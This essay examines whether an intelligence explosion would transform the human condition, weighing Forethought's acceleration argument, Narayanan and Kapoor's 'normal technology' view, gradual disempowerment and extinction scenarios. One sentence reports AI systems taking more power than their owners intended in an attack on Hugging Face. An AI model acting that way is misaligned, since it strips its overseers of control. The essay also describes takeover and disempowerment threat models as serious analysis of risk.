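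The Church's International Theological Commission holds that human dignity is infinite and endures in every circumstance. If so, no machine can destroy it, and technology can only lead people to ignore it. Everyone's dignity would be unchanged even if ageing ended or machines took over government. A believer can therefore agree that the human condition has changed completely but deny that human beings have lost their worth. The working test cannot show whether they have, because it applies only to circumstances.

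### How people see themselves and how they live

In 1917 Sigmund Freud described three blows to human self-love. Copernicus had shown that the earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin that people descend from animals, and Freud himself that people do not consciously control their own minds. The historian Bruce Mazlish added computers to the list in *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1967). By "discontinuity" he meant a supposed gap between people and the rest of the world, not a sudden change in a trend. He thought people would have to stop believing in a gap between themselves and machines, as they had with the earlier gaps.

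Freud's history is questionable. The literary scholar Dennis Danielson points out that many medieval writers considered the centre of the universe its lowest place, so leaving it was hardly a demotion. Even if Freud was right, these blows changed people's ideas but left daily life much as it was. A farmer who learned in 1600 that the earth moves still had to bring in the harvest, and his children were as likely to die young as before. By contrast, the fall in child deaths after 1950 transformed family life without a new theory of what people are.

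Many people may also never adopt a new self-image. In 2024, 165 years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, 37 per cent of American adults told Gallup that God had created human beings in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years. There was also never a single self-image for AI to overturn, since some peoples have seen themselves as rulers of nature and others as relatives of bears. A change in self-image alone therefore cannot pass the working test, because no view of humanity has held for all human lives.

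It might still help cause a change that does pass. Landmann thought that what people believe about themselves affects what they become, and the theologians agree that digital tools alter people's self-understanding as well as their habits. In passages from her book *The AI Mirror* quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Vallor fears that people who are constantly told how slow and biased they are will lose confidence in their own moral and political judgement. This is a warning, and nobody has yet measured such a loss across a whole society. If it happened, voters might stop contesting a machine's decisions because they no longer trusted their own judgement. They could then give up self-rule even to a machine that was unable to seize it.

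## By what steps would an intelligence explosion change the human condition?

People who expect an intelligence explosion to transform human life often get from the one to the other in a single sentence. Written out, the inference has five steps:

1. AI systems improve themselves until they are superintelligent.
2. Superintelligence brings great new power over the physical world, for example through medicine and robots.
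3. That power spreads through economies and institutions until it reaches most people.
4. It changes a basic condition of life, such as ageing or the need to work, and does more than make life comfortable.
5. Whoever controls the power chooses this change or allows it.

How far AI can improve itself and what a superintelligence could do with cells and metals are empirical questions. Measurements so far suggest that the feedback loop of AI improving itself does not yet sustain itself. The spread of a superintelligence's power is partly political, since governments can subsidise, license or ban a technology. Whether a change is basic depends on the facts and on the working test. The last step depends on who holds power and what they want, which measurements of AI cannot settle.

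Cloning shows that politics can stop a technology that already works. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys two decades later, so human cloning is probably feasible. Yet dozens of countries ban it, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. A treatment for ageing would be much harder to ban, because far more people would want it.

If each step had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a chance of about 33 per cent. But some changes would require only some of the steps. For example, people would no longer be the most capable minds as soon as a superintelligence existed, whoever controlled it.

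### A century of progress in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the fullest defence of the middle steps of the chain. According to its abstract, AI could drive a century of technological progress "over just a few years", but the paper's argument supports only the weaker claim that this would take less than a decade.

The argument starts with AI capacity growing much faster than human research effort. In early 2025 the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run an AI system was falling about tenfold a year. Together these trends meant that companies could run about 25 times as many AI systems each year. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The difference hardly matters while AI does little research. But if AI did exactly as much research as people in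 one year, and both growth rates held, total research effort would be 13 times as large a year later.

At 4 per cent a year, research effort grows about fiftyfold in a century. To fit that century's total effort, and so its progress, into ten years, effort must be ten times higher at every stage, ending about 500 times as large as it was at the start. Forethought's more careful model, which allows for duplicated work and harder problems, gives 600, which means effort nearly doubles every year for a decade.

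In Forethought's conservative scenario, AI reaches human level only after training runs have stopped growing, and it never enters a loop of improving its own software. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which in the model produces more than 300 years of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, Forethought then raises the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase. The conservative scenario exceeds even that a thousand times over. (A later passage puts the low estimate at ten billion-fold, which does not match, but either figure would be enough.)

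This scenario does not involve the runaway self-improvement Good described, so AI might bring great new power over the physical world even if self-improvement stalled. Forethought gives only about even odds that AI would accelerate its own progress through software alone.

The huge margin may be overstated, because millions of copies of one system might keep having the same ideas. Any allowance for such duplicated work has to be based on the history of human research, which has grown slowly, and nobody knows whether that allowance would hold for a ten million-fold increase.

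Forethought has a good answer to the objection that experiments are slow. With so much thinking available, researchers could put the equivalent of millions of years of work into designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Forethought also argues that overall progress does not depend on the slowest field. The decade could contain a century of progress even with none in medicine or particle physics, provided mathematics and computer science advanced enough. This defends the claim of a century of progress in a decade but weakens its link to the human condition, since a century of progress in mathematics would not keep anyone from ageing.

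Whether people still need to work depends more on what Forethought calls the industrial explosion. Machines have always needed people to run and repair them, so the supply of workers has limited output. If robots could mine ore, build factories and make more robots, output might double every few years or even every few months. This growth would start slowly, because people would have to help build the first good robots, and Forethought compares the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person's.

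### Decisions that nobody can take back

To show what such speed would mean, Forethought imagines the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought the American government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide. Technology would speed up while human thought and election calendars stayed the same, as if people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

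Forethought expects many of these hasty decisions to be hard to reverse. An automated army could keep a dictator in power, and a regime could store its values in AI systems and copy them unchanged. Machines could keep enforcing a treaty between two states after both had come to regret it. The first country to seize the resources of the solar system might dominate the others without attacking anyone.

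Forethought also doubts that people can leave all these problems to a friendly superintelligence, because some opportunities will have passed by the time it exists. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the eventual power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. They could agree to share power today, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to do so.

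Fast growth can also unseat the powerful. English landowners held most of the country's wealth and political influence at the start of the industrial revolution, and manufacturers overtook them. The example is only partly reassuring, because the landowners had no robot army to keep them in power.

### Adoption is slower than invention

The best argument against the chain is that AI's power will spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

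In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan uses programming to separate the invention of new methods from the development of products and from adoption. Language models are the method, and an AI code editor is a product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Later, people might adapt so fully that they each have software made for their own needs. Laboratories can improve a method within months, but people need years to learn new habits, and organisations need longer to change their structure.

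Electricity is a good precedent for slow adoption. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that factory owners gained little when they merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories around small motors on separate machines. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill, regulators slow adoption further. In a May 2025 post titled "AGI is not a milestone", Narayanan and Kapoor therefore deny that AI will have sudden effects once it reaches some level of ability.

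They also expect people to stay in control, with directing and checking AI becoming a growing part of most jobs. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent and prefer to distinguish capability from power. A system can be very capable and still have little power if people limit what it can do. The distinction is useful, but the attack on Hugging Face in July showed that AI systems can take more power than their owners meant to give them.

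Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay states a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and that because they reject a fast takeoff, they see no need to picture the more distant future. Their argument therefore counts against sudden change much more than against large change. The working test allows about a lifetime, so AI could still meet it by ending the need to work, even if it took forty years to spread, as electricity did. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author understands Narayanan to expect gradual progress over a few decades towards systems that can replace people in much of what they do, and thinks "normal" is the wrong word for that.

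### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

A capable AI system might redesign the firm that uses it, which a dynamo could not do for the factory it powered. The system could study how the firm works, write the software that connects it to the firm's old systems, and teach the staff to use it. Firms spend years training an expert, but they could copy a trained AI system at once. If established firms were still too slow, new firms could start with AI workers and take customers from them.

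This reply is strongest for office work, which consists largely of things that AI can read and write. It is weaker where law, distrust or the human body causes the delay. An excellent AI surgeon would still need a licence, and a treatment for ageing would still need trials. Some critics of the essay make a poorer argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That might explain its popularity, but it has no bearing on how fast firms change.

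The data from 2026 are inconclusive. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62 per cent of people reported using generative AI in May, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Nearly 90 per cent of these users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day, so daily users make up about 15 per cent of the population. A survey by Hartley and colleagues shows a fall in use at work, while surveys by Gallup and by Bick, Blandin and Deming show continued growth towards 50 per cent.

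So people have taken up AI much faster than factories took up electricity, but most of them use it lightly. This is consistent with both sides' views. Anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, and Narayanan and Kapoor never denied that access can be instant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they also warned readers not to revise their view of AI's future because of one product, as some had after the disappointing release of GPT-5. A better test of the reply would be how long firms take to reorganise around each new generation of AI, and whether that time is getting shorter.

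### A changed condition without an explosion

People might also lose control of their societies without any sudden jump in AI's abilities, and without any system trying to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without them. If AI replaces people, the institutions will no longer need them, and their votes and purchases will have less influence.

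In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of GDP. A woman can buy a coffee mainly because somebody needs her work and pays her for it. If AI did the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what she wants.

Governments need their citizens' taxes as well as their obedience. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one whatever happened to its believers.

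This outcome could happen even if nobody wants it, because a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Countries face the same pressure in war. The early signs might be good. In one simplified projection, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task. Fixing one system may also weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them.

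In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain rich, perhaps richer than today, but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment they cannot meet even their basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler path to the same outcome, in which people lose their jobs because of widespread AI use and then can no longer afford necessities. Even relative disempowerment would be a break in collective self-rule if it were irreversible and happened within about a lifetime. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be effectively irreversible, but they do not say how long it would take.

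States sometimes look after people whose labour they do not need. Pensioners mostly neither work nor fight, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote and partly because younger people want their parents looked after. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. These examples suggest votes and loyalties can protect people for a long time. But pensioners live among workers, and Norway still taxes its citizens, so neither case shows what a state would do if it did not need any of its people.

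Competition does not always reward the firm that takes more risks with automation, either. In 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding. But a slow loss of influence is much harder to see than an accident like this.

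In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People appear in them as onlookers, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and in 2023 American screenwriters demanded protection from AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI in different ways, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

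He is right that people will resist, but resistance has had mixed results. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the textile workers, and the machines spread anyway. The farm labourers did better, and in many districts threshing machines did not return on the same scale. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a state with advanced AI might detect and stop a revolt before it began.

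Jedlička's most original idea is that if enough people believe a technological singularity is coming, they may organise powerfully enough to redirect AI development or even prevent the singularity. This institutional upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, might leave ageing and labour unchanged. But political change need not be the last step, because people can act on a forecast before anyone knows whether it is true.

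### Extinction

Some of these paths could lead to human extinction. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could, because people need resources that an AI-run economy might use for something else. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually hand over control and die out as a result, with most of the risk between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal estimate, and no data support so precise a figure. Forethought also worries about new weapons, and calculates that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar.

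Extinction would end the human condition without transforming it, because nobody would be left to live under new conditions. It could also have causes unrelated to intelligent machines, such as an asteroid. The more likely an early extinction is, the less likely it is that people will live to see an end to ageing or labour. Even a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone could leave the human condition unchanged, because the survivors would still grow old, have children and need food.

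### Four cases

Among outcomes in which humanity survives, people seldom defend the one where an intelligence explosion happens and the human condition stays the same. Forethought notes, however, that some people expect human-level AI soon without apparently expecting it to transform the world. Altman's gentle singularity comes close to this position.

| Intelligence explosion | Human condition | Example | Who expects it |
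|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Changes | AI does a century of research in a decade, and most people receive a treatment that ends ageing | Vinge expected an explosion to end the human era. Forethought thinks an explosion more likely than not this century, and that it could greatly extend healthy life |
| Yes | Stays the same | AI becomes superhuman at software and mathematics, while experiments, laws and slow organisations limit its effects elsewhere | Few people. Altman comes closest, and only for the 2030s |
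| No | Changes | AI replaces people in firms, offices and armies until no group of people can reverse the main decisions | Kulveit and colleagues consider it a substantial risk |
| No | Stays the same | AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, and people direct and check it | Narayanan and Kapoor, at least for the period they describe |
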